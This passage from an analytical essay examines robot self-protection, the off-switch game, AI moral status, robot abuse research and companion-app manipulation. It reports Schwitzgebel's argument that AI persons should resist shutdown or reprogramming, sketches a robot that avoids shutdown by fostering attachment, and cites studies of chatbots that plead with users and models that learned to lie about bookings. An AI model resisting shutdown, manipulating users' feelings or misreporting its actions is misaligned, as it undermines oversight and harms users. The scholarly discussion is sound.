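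For a household robot, this is mostly a reason to speak up before it stops. An owner in another room may not know that the robot is holding a pan of hot oil. Once she knows, she can tell it to put the pan down first.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out another limitation of their model. The robot can learn about the owner's preferences only from whether she presses the switch. If it had other sources of information, it might do better to disable the switch, consult them and then decide for itself.

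### Owners who can't choose

Some owners have no settled preference for the robot to discover. Suppose Harriet can't say whether it matters more to her to keep her father's old robot or to give its parts to a school. If someone makes her choose, her choice might change from one day to the next.

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that a person in this position will look irrational to a robot that expects her always to have a preference. The robot then has less reason to defer to her, although she has made no mistake. They propose letting people answer that two options are incomparable. Until Harriet can decide, the robot should probably stay intact, since she can still give away the parts later.

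They also suggest a stricter rule for shutdown. A robot that placed a fixed value on staying on would have a reason to stop its owner from pressing the switch, and one that placed a fixed value on being off would have a reason to provoke her into pressing it. Its preference should therefore depend on what she has said. Once she has told it to shut down, that instruction should have "lexical priority" over its other tasks, meaning that no benefit from those tasks could justify disobeying.

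Under this rule, no value of s could make the robot resist. But the car would also stop for the toddler, unless its designers had already decided whose instructions count. Russell's game explains why the car should ignore the toddler and obey an adult, but the robot has to judge which of the two it is dealing with.

### Orders that can't be reversed

A robot can start again after switching off by mistake, but not after climbing into a crusher. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the owner of the 2,050-euro delivery robot has confused it with another one. If she tells it to go into the crusher, checking with her is worth 41 euros. If she tells it to switch off for the night, a mistake might cost her 10 euros in missed deliveries, so checking is worth only 20 cents.

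The robot should therefore switch off at once, but ask before it destroys itself. It is still giving way when it asks, as long as it accepts the answer and doesn't keep asking to gain time. It should not stop to ask if the delay would defeat the purpose of the order, for example if its owner has sent it into a burning house to rescue her dog.

### The Sun Probe

These calculations include only human gains and losses. If the robot had experiences and a life that mattered in its own right, its readiness to give way might look like a wrong its makers had done to it rather than good design.

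Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, imagine a space probe with human-like intelligence and emotions. Its makers want it conscious because it has to develop scientific theories and adjust its instruments faster than anyone on Earth could direct it. As soon as it leaves the factory, it sets off on a three-day dive into the Sun. It knows its makers gave it the desire to do this, wholeheartedly approves, and dies in ecstasy as it sends back its last findings.

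Schwitzgebel and Garza find the Sun Probe the hardest of their four cases and are more confident about the other three. One is the novelist Douglas Adams's talking cow, which longs for diners to eat it. Another is Robo-Jeeves, a butler who would gladly burn off his legs to make his owner smile. The last is an AI soldier that will throw itself in front of a truck even if the truck has only a 5% chance of killing a human comrade. By assumption, these beings matter as much morally as the people they serve, yet they treat their own lives as worth far less. Schwitzgebel and Garza therefore propose a Self-Respect Design Policy, under which any AI that deserves human-like moral consideration should properly appreciate its own value.

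A machine built on Russell's principles would often behave like that soldier. If people value saving a life at 5,000,000 euros, a 5% risk of death counts as a loss of 250,000 euros, far more than the 2,050 euros they would lose with the robot. The robot would not burn off its legs to make someone smile, but only because replacing them would cost people more than the smile is worth to them.

Like Russell's machine, Robo-Jeeves has to change his desires when his owner's change, even if the owner has no good reason. Schwitzgebel and Garza think this is incompatible with self-respect, because Jeeves never seriously considers for himself what is worth valuing. Although this dependence would make a person servile, it makes a tool easier to control. It is why a laundry robot stops avoiding puddles when its owner no longer cares about it.

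The Sun Probe is different because it serves science rather than a master, and a human scientist might willingly die for such a mission. Schwitzgebel and Garza suspect the problem is how it came to have its desires. They compare it with a Second Probe that grows up with robot parents, goes to school, considers other ways of living and eventually chooses the same dive. The two probes might end up differing only in their memories, but Schwitzgebel and Garza think the Second Probe's choice is more truly its own. They conclude that an AI able to reflect on its values should have time to explore them and perhaps change them.

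Asking the probe for its consent would not be enough. In Schwitzgebel's short story *Passion of the Sun Probe*, mission control offers the probe an asteroid to live on instead of diving into the Sun. The probe is so absorbed in its data that it barely attends to the question. It estimates that it would be 18.2 times happier on the asteroid but says it prefers the Sun anyway, and mission control accepts this as free and informed consent. It is hard to see what asking could have revealed, since the probe's makers had designed it to want the dive.

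### Should a machine be able to refuse?

Schwitzgebel (2025) goes further in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, arguing that AI systems with human-like moral standing should be inclined to resist people who try to reprogram them or shut them down, even by harmful means if warranted. He writes that a soldier who dies to save a child may be admirable, but that dying to save the child's left hand would be a mistake. He thinks an AI, however happy, would lack self-respect if it could never put its own life ahead of somebody's hand.

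One of Schwitzgebel's arguments starts from the widely shared view that it is good to recognise the moral worth of other people. If you saw a train full of passengers in a mirror and then noticed that you were one of them, it would be strange to conclude that you alone deserved no respect. Schwitzgebel doesn't expect to persuade classical utilitarians, who may consider a world full of delighted servants a very good one. He also allows an exception if a safe and obedient AI person were the only way to save humanity.

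The off-switch game helps show when such a machine would have a reason to resist. Let s now stand for the machine's own loss, and suppose the machine counts it correctly. If Harriet ignores that loss, waiting is worth 18 − 0.4s, and the machine should bypass her once s exceeds 20. If she gives it full weight, waiting is worth 18 − 0.4s + s²/200, and the machine has no reason to resist. A machine with interests of its own could therefore accept the switch, as long as its owner took those interests into account. This fits Schwitzgebel's view that AI persons should rebel if people treat them badly enough, though he might object that an owner has no right to weigh a person's life against a hotel booking.

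The formulas are the same as before, so a machine defending a life that matters would behave just like one with an arbitrary bonus for survival. An owner who doesn't know whether her machine has experiences can't tell from its resistance whether she is wronging it or dealing with a design fault.

### Servants who enjoy their work

In *Designing People to Serve*, the philosopher Steve Petersen argues that designing a willing servant need not wrong it. He imagines a "Person-o-Matic", a machine that can make a person with any desires its user selects, such as someone who gets as much pleasure from freshly folded laundry as people get from a good meal. He argues that nobody chooses their basic desires, and that it is hard to see why evolution may supply them but a designer may not. Labrador retrievers really want to fetch, even though breeders selected them for it.

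Petersen imagines that natural selection produces people who love helping others above all else. Giving birth to one of them would not be wrong. The Person-o-Matic could make an exact duplicate of such a person, and Petersen sees no reason why making the duplicate would be wrong if the birth was not.

This is a strong argument against the view that designed desires can never be a person's own. It is a weaker defense of the Sun Probe, since a love of laundry doesn't require anyone's death. Schwitzgebel also replies that a contented human dishwasher still puts his own interests first and can quit if conditions get worse, while a perfectly aligned machine would do neither.

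Petersen says an artificial person should be able to reflect on its desires and reconsider them, as Gandhi could reason himself out of eating. But a servant that can reconsider its desire to fold laundry can also reconsider whether to let its owner switch it off. It would not defer to its owner as dependably as Russell wants, so Petersen is defending a different kind of machine from Russell's.

### What would the machine lose?

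Another reply is that death is bad mainly for those who want to live. Death cuts short people's plans and attachments, but a machine that doesn't value its own existence might lose nothing when its owner switches it off. On this view, the probe in the story does well to get its dive. But if the happiness it would have had is what matters, the probe loses a great deal, because it gives up an existence it expects to be 18.2 times happier.

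Even if the first view is right, a maker could use it to excuse almost anything by building a machine without a desire to live. Schwitzgebel objects to that decision. He also rejects the defence that the machine would otherwise not have existed. He imagines parents who have a child only on the understanding that they will give it a happy life and painlessly kill it at age nine to save money. The child may be glad to have lived, but the parents still act wrongly.

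Backups offer a more practical way to reduce the conflict. If an owner saves a machine's memory and later restarts the machine, switching it off may be closer to putting it to sleep than to killing it. Suppose a backup reduces the machine's own loss from 30 to 5. Even if Harriet ignores that loss, waiting is now worth 16 instead of 6, so the machine should give way. This works only if somebody restarts the machine. It also requires either that the restarted machine is the same individual or that what matters is the continuation of its memories and projects.

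Schwitzgebel and Garza would rather people not build machines whose moral status is unclear. They warn that people might otherwise let five humans die in a fire to save six robots that turn out to feel nothing, or might treat real persons as slaves. Schwitzgebel concludes that designers should make an AI safe and aligned only if they know it lacks human-like moral standing.

Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone will settle within the next twenty years which machines are conscious. If he is right, his rule would forbid building a fully deferential machine whenever there was serious doubt about whether it was a person, even if the machine never objected to being switched off. Russell left room for this conclusion when he told 80,000 Hours that conscious machines would change the calculation and might rule out the enterprise.

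## What should it do when strangers damage it or people disagree about it?

In Asimov's *The Bicentennial Man* (1976), the robot Andrew gets lost on its way to the library and asks two young men for directions. A court has declared Andrew free, so it has no owner. The men order it to undress, stand on its head and lie on the ground, and they discuss ordering it to take itself apart because it would be fun to watch. One of them thinks nobody can object, since "We're not damaging property."

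Andrew lies where it is, because under the Three Laws obedience outranks self-protection. It may not fight back either, since that might injure the men. George, whose grandfather once owned Andrew, happens to arrive in time. He tells Andrew to walk towards the men, and they run away.

Andrew had asked for and won its freedom, so it has no owner who can complain about the damage. George later campaigns to change the law, pointing out that anybody can order any robot to destroy itself "for any reason, or for no reason". The legislature eventually forbids some orders that harm robots, but the law has many qualifications and weak penalties.

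A machine guided by preferences would have no general duty to obey strangers. It would treat an order as evidence of what the speaker wants, and weigh that against what everyone else affected wants. Suppose the two men would each pay 20 euros for the spectacle. Andrew has been with George's family for over seventy years and earned much of its money, so the family would lose far more than 40 euros, and Andrew should get up and leave. But it should obey a firefighter it had never met who ordered it into a burning house to reach a child.

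The 40 euros may be too generous. Russell suggests in *Human Compatible*, following the economist John Harsanyi, that a machine could reasonably ignore a wish to hurt another person out of malice. That would cover a vandal who smashes a robot to upset its owner, but not clearly Andrew's two young men, who seem bored and curious and don't know the family.

The sum offers less protection to a robot that nobody cares about. If its owner has died, nobody uses it and nobody else minds, then taking it apart is justified even if someone gets only 40 euros' worth of fun from it. But a working robot is usually worth something to whoever finds it next, so the total value of keeping it intact will seldom be that low.

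### Whose preferences count?

Andrew's refusal depends on the family's wishes, and the family doesn't own it. A machine that considered only its owner's wishes would have had no reason to do anything, including refuse. A designer could instead have the machine consider both its owner and its users, or consider everyone equally, as Russell provisionally assumes.

The three rules can give different answers. Suppose a company owns a care robot that helps a woman, Ruth, in her flat. The company would gain 1,500 euros by scrapping it for parts. Ruth would lose 1,800 euros' worth of help and companionship. Her neighbour, who hears it rolling at night, would pay 400 euros to be rid of it.

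| Whose preferences count | For keeping it | For scrapping it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's alone | 0 | 1,500 | Scrap |
| The owner's and the user's | 1,800 | 1,500 | Keep, by 300 |
| Everyone's equally | 1,800 | 1,900 | Scrap, by 100 |

The first and last rules happen to agree here. If the neighbour moved away, a robot that counted everyone's preferences would favour being kept, but one that counted only its owner's would not.

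A robot that counts everyone's preferences also has a reason to look for an option better than the first two. If Ruth had rubber wheels fitted for 50 euros and the noise stopped, keeping the robot would be the better option by 250 euros. A robot that counts only its owner's preferences would have no reason to suggest the wheels.

### What ownership adds

Many people would say that the company may scrap its robot even if Ruth loses more than the company gains, because they think ownership includes the right to decide. A sum of preferences doesn't include that right. In the sum, the company's 1,500 euros count the same as anyone else's.

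Theft makes the gap easier to see. Suppose a thief would get 5,000 euros' worth of use out of a robot whose owner gets only 2,000. If the robot only compared these amounts, it would go with the thief, because he would gain 3,000 euros more than the owner would lose.

A defender of the sum can reply that people also want to live in a society where their belongings are safe. If robots went off with whoever valued them most, owners would spend money on locks, and fewer people would buy robots. Those losses belong in the calculation too and could easily exceed 3,000 euros. The reply probably works for theft, but it makes the owner's right depend on a forecast about other people's behaviour. The robot might get that forecast wrong, or find a case in which nobody would ever know about the theft.

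Russell recognises a version of the problem in *Human Compatible*, where he imagines a household robot that leaves its owner to make her own dinner because people in Somalia need help more urgently. Nobody would buy such a robot, so he thinks it will need some special loyalty to its owner, perhaps in proportion to what she paid.

A little loyalty can decide a close case. With the rubber wheels fitted, keeping Ruth's robot is worth 1,750 euros to her. If the robot counts the company's 1,500 euros at 1.2 times their value, the company wins by 1,800 to 1,750. But this loyalty is only a weight, so the robot would side with Ruth again if she stood to lose 10,000 euros. A right to decide would not be overridden just because Ruth's loss had grown.

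Property rights also let people settle the matter between themselves. Ruth could buy the robot for 1,600 euros, which would leave the company 100 euros better off than scrapping it and Ruth 150 euros better off than losing it. This works only if she has the money. Rights can limit the owner too. If the company has promised Ruth a robot until December, it can't simply take hers away in June because spare parts have become expensive.

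The robot should not enforce its own answer by hiding from the company's van, for much the same reasons that it should normally leave its off switch alone. It can tell the company what Ruth would lose and tell Ruth what the company is planning, then leave them to negotiate or go to court.

The weakest claims come from people who neither own nor use the machine. Monash Lens' *Is it OK to kick a robot dog?* (2023) argues that other people's distress is a reason not to kick a robot, but not a very powerful one, since anything a person does may upset someone, even when it is clearly right. It also points out that damage to property can't explain why people feel disturbed when a robot's owner abuses it, since those onlookers lose neither money nor the use of the robot. A robot has to give their discomfort some weight if it counts everyone's preferences, and none if it counts only its owner's.

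### Getting out of the way

When strangers attack a robot, its owner and its users usually want the same thing, so the choice of rule matters less. The robot still has to decide what to do, and the easiest option is often to leave.

In 2015 the roboticist Dražen Brščić and his colleagues described a robot that avoided abuse from children in a shopping mall. Children there persistently blocked its path, and some insulted it or even kicked and punched it. The robot had difficulty talking them out of this, so the researchers built a statistical model of when abuse occurred and combined it with a simulator of how pedestrians move. The robot could then predict abuse and escape before it began. It escaped by moving closer to nearby adults, according to *Inducing Bystander Interventions During Robot Abuse with Social Mechanisms* (Tan, Vázquez and colleagues, 2018).

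The method lowered the number of abuse cases in the mall. But Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda (2024) acknowledge in *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse* that the robot had to interrupt its task each time. The children therefore still disrupted its work.

The formula for precautions gives a rough idea of when the robot should leave. Suppose an attack would cost people 500 euros on average, and leaving costs them 10 euros in lost work. The robot should then leave once the chance of an attack passes 2%. At that threshold, it would run away from many children who only wanted to look at it. If their disappointment adds another 15 euros to the cost of leaving, the threshold rises to 5%. But a robot that somebody pushes over may fall on a child, so it sometimes has a reason to leave for the sake of the children who are bothering it.

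Nishiwaki and colleagues tried to keep the robot patrolling by making it act angry. In their laboratory, 23 young schoolchildren could obstruct the robot under four conditions. In one, it only made calm requests. In the other three, if a child kept blocking it, the robot acted furious, acted quietly angry or scolded the child. Its software kept a score that rose by two points for every second of obstruction and fell by half a point for every second without it. The robot acted mildly angry at 65 points and strongly angry at 95, so a child had to block it for about half a minute before its manner changed.

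Only the furious version clearly reduced how often children obstructed the robot. It waved an arm, turned from side to side and loudly told children to get out of the way. They obstructed it 2.91 times on average, compared with 4.65 times for the calm robot. The total time they spent in its way did not fall significantly, apparently because some children weren't deterred. Thirteen of the 23 said they were curious about the robot's behaviour or amused by it, and one found it a little funny to make the robot angry.

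Nine children called the furious robot scary. A robot that counts everyone's preferences has to count that fear too, and two fewer interruptions on a patrol may not outweigh it. Nishiwaki and colleagues leave open whether robots should show anger at all. If robots do, the researchers would have them become angry slowly, and only at children who keep ignoring polite requests.

### Will anyone step in?

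Tan and colleagues tested whether bystanders would defend a robot. Each of their 48 participants did a memory task beside Cozmo, a small toy robot, and a young man who was secretly working for the researchers. Whenever he made a mistake, he took his frustration out on Cozmo, at first by insulting it and later by shaking it and knocking it over.

Forty-five of the 48 set Cozmo upright again, 38 of them in front of the man, after about seven seconds on average. Nobody told him outright to stop, but 27 made a discouraging remark, such as asking why he was angry.

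The reasons they gave match the three kinds of value fairly well. Some felt bad for the robot, some wanted it to keep working, and some were afraid it would break. One said, "I don't have robot repair money." Of the 21 who said they hadn't intervened, five felt it was not their place, and one wrote that how someone treats an object is "their own business". This again appeals to the owner's right to decide, although the young man didn't own Cozmo either.

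Cozmo ignored the abuse in some sessions, acted sad and then angry in others, and in the rest looked sad and shut down for 15 seconds. Tan and colleagues found no significant effect of the robot's reaction on how many people intervened, although Nishiwaki and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that a robot's emotional reactions can bring bystanders to its aid. The shutdown made people more distressed and more likely to think the man had mistreated the robot verbally, and the angry noises annoyed some people.

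Other robots' reactions may affect whether people defend a robot. IEEE Spectrum's *Can Robots Keep Humans from Abusing Other Robots?* reports a 2020 experiment at Yale in which a man abused one of three Cozmo robots. People stepped in more often when the other two turned towards the abused robot and looked sad than when they did nothing. They did not report more empathy for it, so it isn't clear why they stepped in. The man also pointed out that the other robots looked sad, which may have hinted to people that they should intervene.

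A more recent study measured feelings instead of actions. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed 201 people a 35-second video of somebody abusing a robot. Viewers reported more anger when the robot was two-legged (4.19) or humanoid (4.12) than when it was a six-legged "spider" whose legs a man broke one by one (3.04). Those who saw the spider tended to discuss technical damage, while those who saw the more human-looking robots condemned the abuser's character, and some of them wanted protections like those for animals.

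*Whether We Care, How We Reason* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adds that a robot's human likeness affects whether people care about its abuse, while people's moral outlook affects how they argue about it. The sample size and the three robots were the same, so this is probably not independent evidence. The videos also showed different kinds of abuse, so it is hard to attribute the effect to the robot's shape alone.

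People may do much less on a street than they did in Tan's laboratory. *Peek into the `White-Box'* (2025) describes a field study in which a robot got into difficulty and passers-by could help. Nine people didn't notice that it needed help, three were in a hurry, and another nine understood the problem but were indifferent. Those who stopped for a closer look did so mainly out of curiosity. Two people were also concerned about the robot's owner or the person it was serving.

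Calling for help can also put the helper in danger. Suppose an attack has a 30% chance of destroying the 2,050-euro delivery robot, and a passer-by could reduce that to 10%. Her help would save 410 euros on average. If people value avoiding a serious injury at 1,000,000 euros, the robot should not ask her if her risk of serious injury exceeds about 4 in 10,000. The risk is probably lower than that if the attacker is a bored ten-year-old, but if he is a drunk man with a crowbar, the robot should call the police instead of involving her.

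### Fighting back

People seem to dislike the idea of a robot defending itself by force. In *The morality of abusing a robot*, Bartneck and Keijsers (2020) used a video in which several men torment a robot with kicks and a hockey stick until it fights back. Animators had replaced a human actor with the robot, so the researchers could also show the original scenes with a human victim. Each of the 127 people in the analysis saw one version. They judged the abuse about equally wrong whether the victim was a robot or a man, but judged the robot's retaliation more harshly than the man's, mainly because they saw it as more abusive.

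A preference-guided robot has to count that disapproval, but the disapproval might not be enough to stop it. Suppose a famous robot has two million followers, each of whom would pay one euro to save it. Together they would pay 2,000,000 euros, twice the figure for a serious injury. If the robot could save itself only by breaking a vandal's leg, it might calculate that it should do so.

American law normally lets a person use reasonable force to protect property, usually after asking the other person to stop, but not force likely to kill or seriously injure. The standard case is *Katko v. Briney*, which the Iowa Supreme Court decided in 1971. After a series of break-ins at an empty farmhouse, the Brineys tied a shotgun to a bed and ran a wire from the trigger to the bedroom door. Marvin Katko broke in to look for old bottles and jars, opened the door and was shot in the leg. He was a trespasser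 and a thief, but the jury awarded him $30,000 and the court upheld the award, because the law values human safety above property rights.

The court also relied on the principle that an owner may not do with a mechanical device what she could not lawfully do in person. A robot is much more discriminating than a shotgun on a wire, but the principle applies equally to it. States differ in how much force they allow. Texas permits deadly force to protect property in some cases, such as certain thefts at night, but its separate rule on protective devices excludes any device that is designed to cause death or serious injury or that the user knows is likely to cause it.

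The limit on force does not rise with the value of the property. An owner may not shoot somebody to save a painting, even one worth more than 2,000,000 euros, and a robot's followers can't give it a permission that its owner lacks. Derived self-protection rests entirely on what people would lose, so it gives the robot no other basis for using more force. An engineer should therefore fix the robot's maximum force at the legal limit. Within that limit, the robot can ask the attacker to stop, sound an alarm, record what happens and pull away, though a heavy robot needs to do so carefully.

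*Should Robots Have Standing?* (Gerdes, Coeckelbergh and Gunkel, 2022) summarises work by the legal scholar Kamil Mamak on how people's concern for robots can conflict with the law. The law typically puts human welfare first and sometimes requires people to protect a human before a thing.

A stranger may also be justified in damaging the machine. In "Self-Defense Against Robots and Drones" (2015), Michael Froomkin and Zak Colangelo ask when people may use force against a machine that trespasses or seems to threaten them. They argue that the law should give people broad scope to defend their privacy, because once a drone has left with intimate recordings, the harm is hard to undo. A woman who knocks down a drone outside her bedroom window may be acting reasonably even if its camera was off, because she can't tell.

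Froomkin and Colangelo therefore propose banning armed robots and requiring lights or markings that show what a robot can do, along with an identifying number that can be traced to its owner. Markings would also protect robots, because fewer people would attack them out of fear. A robot under attack should consider whether it is somewhere it shouldn't be, and leave.

### When somebody's life depends on the machine

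If a stranger starts smashing a robot that keeps a patient's ventilator running, the attack endangers the patient, so the law on defending other people applies as well as the law on defending property. A person may generally use reasonable force to defend someone else, which can include deadly force in an extreme case. The jury instructions in *Katko* likewise made an exception for a trespasser who was endangering human life.

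The robot has this greater permission because the patient is in danger, and loses it when the danger ends. Once a nurse has connected a spare ventilator, the robot is just expensive equipment again, and if it can't get away, it has to let the attacker finish breaking it. It should also use no more force than the patient's safety requires. If it can protect the patient by locking the door and calling for help, it shouldn't hit anybody.

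*Katko* does not settle whether an owner may leave such a decision to a machine. The principle about devices suggests that a robot could do what its owner might lawfully have done had she been in the room. But she could have seen that the apparent attacker was a confused relative tripping over a cable. A robot that mistook him for a threat could kill him to defend a patient who was never in danger. The ban that Froomkin and Colangelo propose would at least deny it a weapon, though a strong arm can still do a lot of harm. A hospital could avoid most of the problem by keeping a second ventilator beside the bed.

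## Can the machine make itself more valued, and so better protected?

A spare ventilator beside the bed reduces what a patient would lose if somebody smashed the robot, so the robot should try less hard to protect itself. If the robot talked the hospital out of buying the spare, its destruction would harm people more, and it would have a stronger reason to avoid damage.

Any machine with derived self-protection can make itself more valued if its conduct affects how much people would lose without it. It could raise that loss by being more useful, by making people dependent on it or by making them fond of it. It would then protect itself more, even though nobody had changed its objective and people might be no better off.

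### Usefulness and dependence

Suppose a robot cooks for a family. A week with the robot is worth 100 euros to them and a week without it is worth 40, so they lose 60 euros for each week it is out of order. If the robot learned better recipes, a week with it might be worth 130. If it did all the cooking until the family forgot how, a week without it might be worth only 10. Either way, the loss rises to 90 euros, so the robot should take the same extra care of itself.

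Most families would welcome the better recipes and object to losing the ability to feed themselves. Russell's first principle leads to the same conclusions. If the robot has a 2% chance of being out of order in any week, an average week is worth 98.80 euros. Better recipes raise that to 128.20, while forgetting how to cook lowers it to 98.20. By its own objective, the robot therefore gains when it becomes more useful and loses when it makes the family dependent. But the loss from dependence is only 60 cents a week, so if the effort of staying in practice is as bad for the family as losing a euro a week, the robot should let them forget.

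Russell would also count the harm of dependence. He told 80,000 Hours that in the long run people do not want to be enfeebled or overly dependent on machines, and that the first principle already covers this wish. A properly designed machine would sometimes refuse to tie a person's shoelaces, as parents do when a child needs to learn. If the family would pay 5 euros a week to remain able to cook, the robot should leave some dinners to them. They may not welcome this at the time, and Russell concedes in *Human Compatible* that people may overrule machines that advise them to keep their skills.

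*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) counts a lost skill as disempowering only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on them. It gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS, which is no great loss. By the same standard, a family that forgot how to darn socks would not be disempowered, though it would be if it forgot how to decide which relatives to invite for Christmas.

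### When attachment rises from 100 to 1,000 euros

Fondness is harder to assess. The delivery robot's destruction would cost people 2,050 euros, of which 100 is attachment value. Suppose it learns to greet customers by name and ask about their dogs, and its attachment value rises to 1,000 euros. The loss would then be 2,950 euros, so avoiding a 2% risk of destruction would be worth 59 euros instead of 41. A 50-euro detour to avoid that risk, which the robot would have declined before, would now be worthwhile.

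Whether the robot has gained anything by its own objective depends on how its condition is scored, which made no difference earlier. Attachment entered the robot's utility as C × m, where C is how much people care about the robot's condition and m is that condition. An engineer could score an intact robot as 1 and a wrecked one as 0, or an intact robot as 0 and a wrecked one as −1. While C is fixed, both scales lead to the same decisions, because wrecking the robot lowers its utility by C on either scale, but they can lead to different decisions once the robot can change C.

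On the scale from 1 to 0, the new attachment adds 900 euros for as long as the robot is intact, so the robot has a strong reason to make itself loved and would accept almost 900 euros' worth of other costs to people to do so. On the scale from 0 to −1, the attachment adds nothing while the robot is intact. People now bear a 50-euro detour instead of an average loss of 41 euros, so the robot has left them 9 euros worse off. It would do better to make itself less lovable. If it were due for scrapping, it could insult the customers until nobody minded losing it, which would also be tampering with their feelings.

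The right scale depends on whether people benefit from their fondness for the robot. If they enjoy its company, their well-being has improved, and the robot should count that as a benefit. If they would only be more upset to lose it, they have gained nothing. An experiment on chatbots suggests people can become more attached to a machine without enjoying it more.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted a language model's internal workings to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the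 difference had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people felt about 6 points sadder on average when conversations with the warm versions ended, and this sadness grew over the month. The warm versions brought no measurable improvement in emotional or social health.

About 23% of the participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern. The effect is modest, and much of the increase in sadness appeared in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access. Still, the result shows that a robot shouldn't treat rising attachment as proof that it is doing people good.

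### Whose wishes count, and when

At the end of the ninth chapter of *Human Compatible*, Russell distinguishes a preference update, in which somebody learns what they already liked, from a preference change. He has never tried durian, a fruit that some people love and others compare to sewage. If he tasted it and found that he liked it, that would be an update, whereas a drug that made him crave it would change his preferences.

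An owner may discover during a week of repairs how much she relied on her robot, or learn that shutting it down would erase her photographs. In either case, she has updated her view of what the robot is worth to her. A robot that provides such information may become better protected, but only because its owner now has a more accurate idea of what she would lose. Flattery that makes her unable to part with the robot is closer to drugging her.

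Under Russell's principles, a machine should follow the current preferences of current people. Since he defines these as preferences over whole future lives, they can include a wish to become fond of something. Suppose a widower buys a robot to iron his shirts. The robot has a reason to be friendly if he would prefer a future in which they become friends, but it should only do the ironing if he would find that future depressing.

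The widower may feel differently after a year of friendship with the robot, and Russell does not settle which view should prevail. He notes that doctors face the same problem when patients change their minds about treatment after falling seriously ill. He also explains that a machine might try to change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. The widower's robot is already in his house, so a wish to have it there would be among the easiest to satisfy.

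Russell worked on the problem further with Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In one of their examples, an AI system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob doesn't want this, and rates the first exposure at −100. Once he believes, he rates each further exposure at +100. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him.

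The same calculation would lead a robot to annoy its owner for a few weeks if she would then be devoted to it for years. Her initial wishes imply that it should leave her alone, but her later wishes imply that it was right to persist. Whether she would endorse its persistence on reflection probably depends on how it won her over. She might be happy to have grown fond of it because it cooked well, but appalled to learn that it had read her diary to find out what would move her.

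A robot that can influence its owner's feelings can avoid being switched off without tampering with its off switch. In the hotel example, once damaging Robbie would be worse for Harriet than a loss of 40, she would never switch him off over a bad booking. This is ordinary derived self-protection if her attachment is genuine and welcome, but if Robbie manufactured it, he has disabled the switch by changing her feelings.

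### Apps that answer a goodbye with a plea

Companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, already use such tactics. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six popular apps in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. In each of 200 conversations per app, they had a language model play the user for four exchanges, then sent a scripted goodbye and recorded the app's reply.

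| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average is 37.4% for the first five apps and about 31% for all six. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the companion, hinted at something the user would miss, or described grabbing the user by the arm. These figures cover only replies to a goodbye, and in three sets of conversations with real people, just 12% to 23% of conversations included one.

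De Freitas and colleagues tested the tactics by having 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion the researchers had designed and then say goodbye. After a polite farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 further messages. When the companion said there was one more thing it wanted to say, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. When it pleaded that it existed solely for them and needed them, they stayed for 42 seconds. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint of something more. Anger helped explain the extra messages people sent after each of the manipulative farewells, but not the extra time they stayed. Enjoyment and guilt explained neither. A later experiment with 1,160 people found that the hint of something more worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

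A machine can briefly hold somebody's attention without becoming more valuable to them. Among people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the farewells and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral farewell and 70 after the needy plea, so begging may well make a machine less valued. The average was only 43 after the hint of something more, which makes that tactic more attractive to a company and harder for users to recognise.

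None of this requires the chatbot to care whether it survives. Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, extras and advertising, so their makers profit when people stay longer. Flourish, the app with no manipulative replies, belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time. One exception can't prove that money explains the difference, but it shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulative replies.

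A company may not have to design the pleas. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a language model with simulated users, rewarding it only for their approval. In one setting, it learned to claim that it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed. In another, users described harmful urges, and only 2% of them would reward encouragement. The model learned to recognise and encourage those users while giving everyone else sensible advice. If users approve of a chatbot that seems to need them, the same training could produce one that begs them to stay.

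Real users sometimes approve of conversations that may harm them. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and found severe potential for disempowerment in fewer than one in a thousand. But in separate feedback data, users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe such potential more often than usual. Some people who had sent messages written by the chatbot later regretted it, and one wrote, "I should have listened to my own intuition".

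### Dependence over weeks and months

Studies of chatbot users suggest that fondness, heavy use and dependence do not always go together. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. Those who used it for longer each day ended up more emotionally dependent on it, lonelier and less sociable with other people. The participants largely chose how long to talk, and nobody went without a chatbot, so the study can't show that the extra time caused these problems.

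People assigned a machine with an emotionally engaging voice used it for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for those who used text. But for the same amount of use, they were slightly less dependent than the text users. So an appealing machine does not necessarily create dependence directly, though it may encourage the heavier use that goes with dependence.

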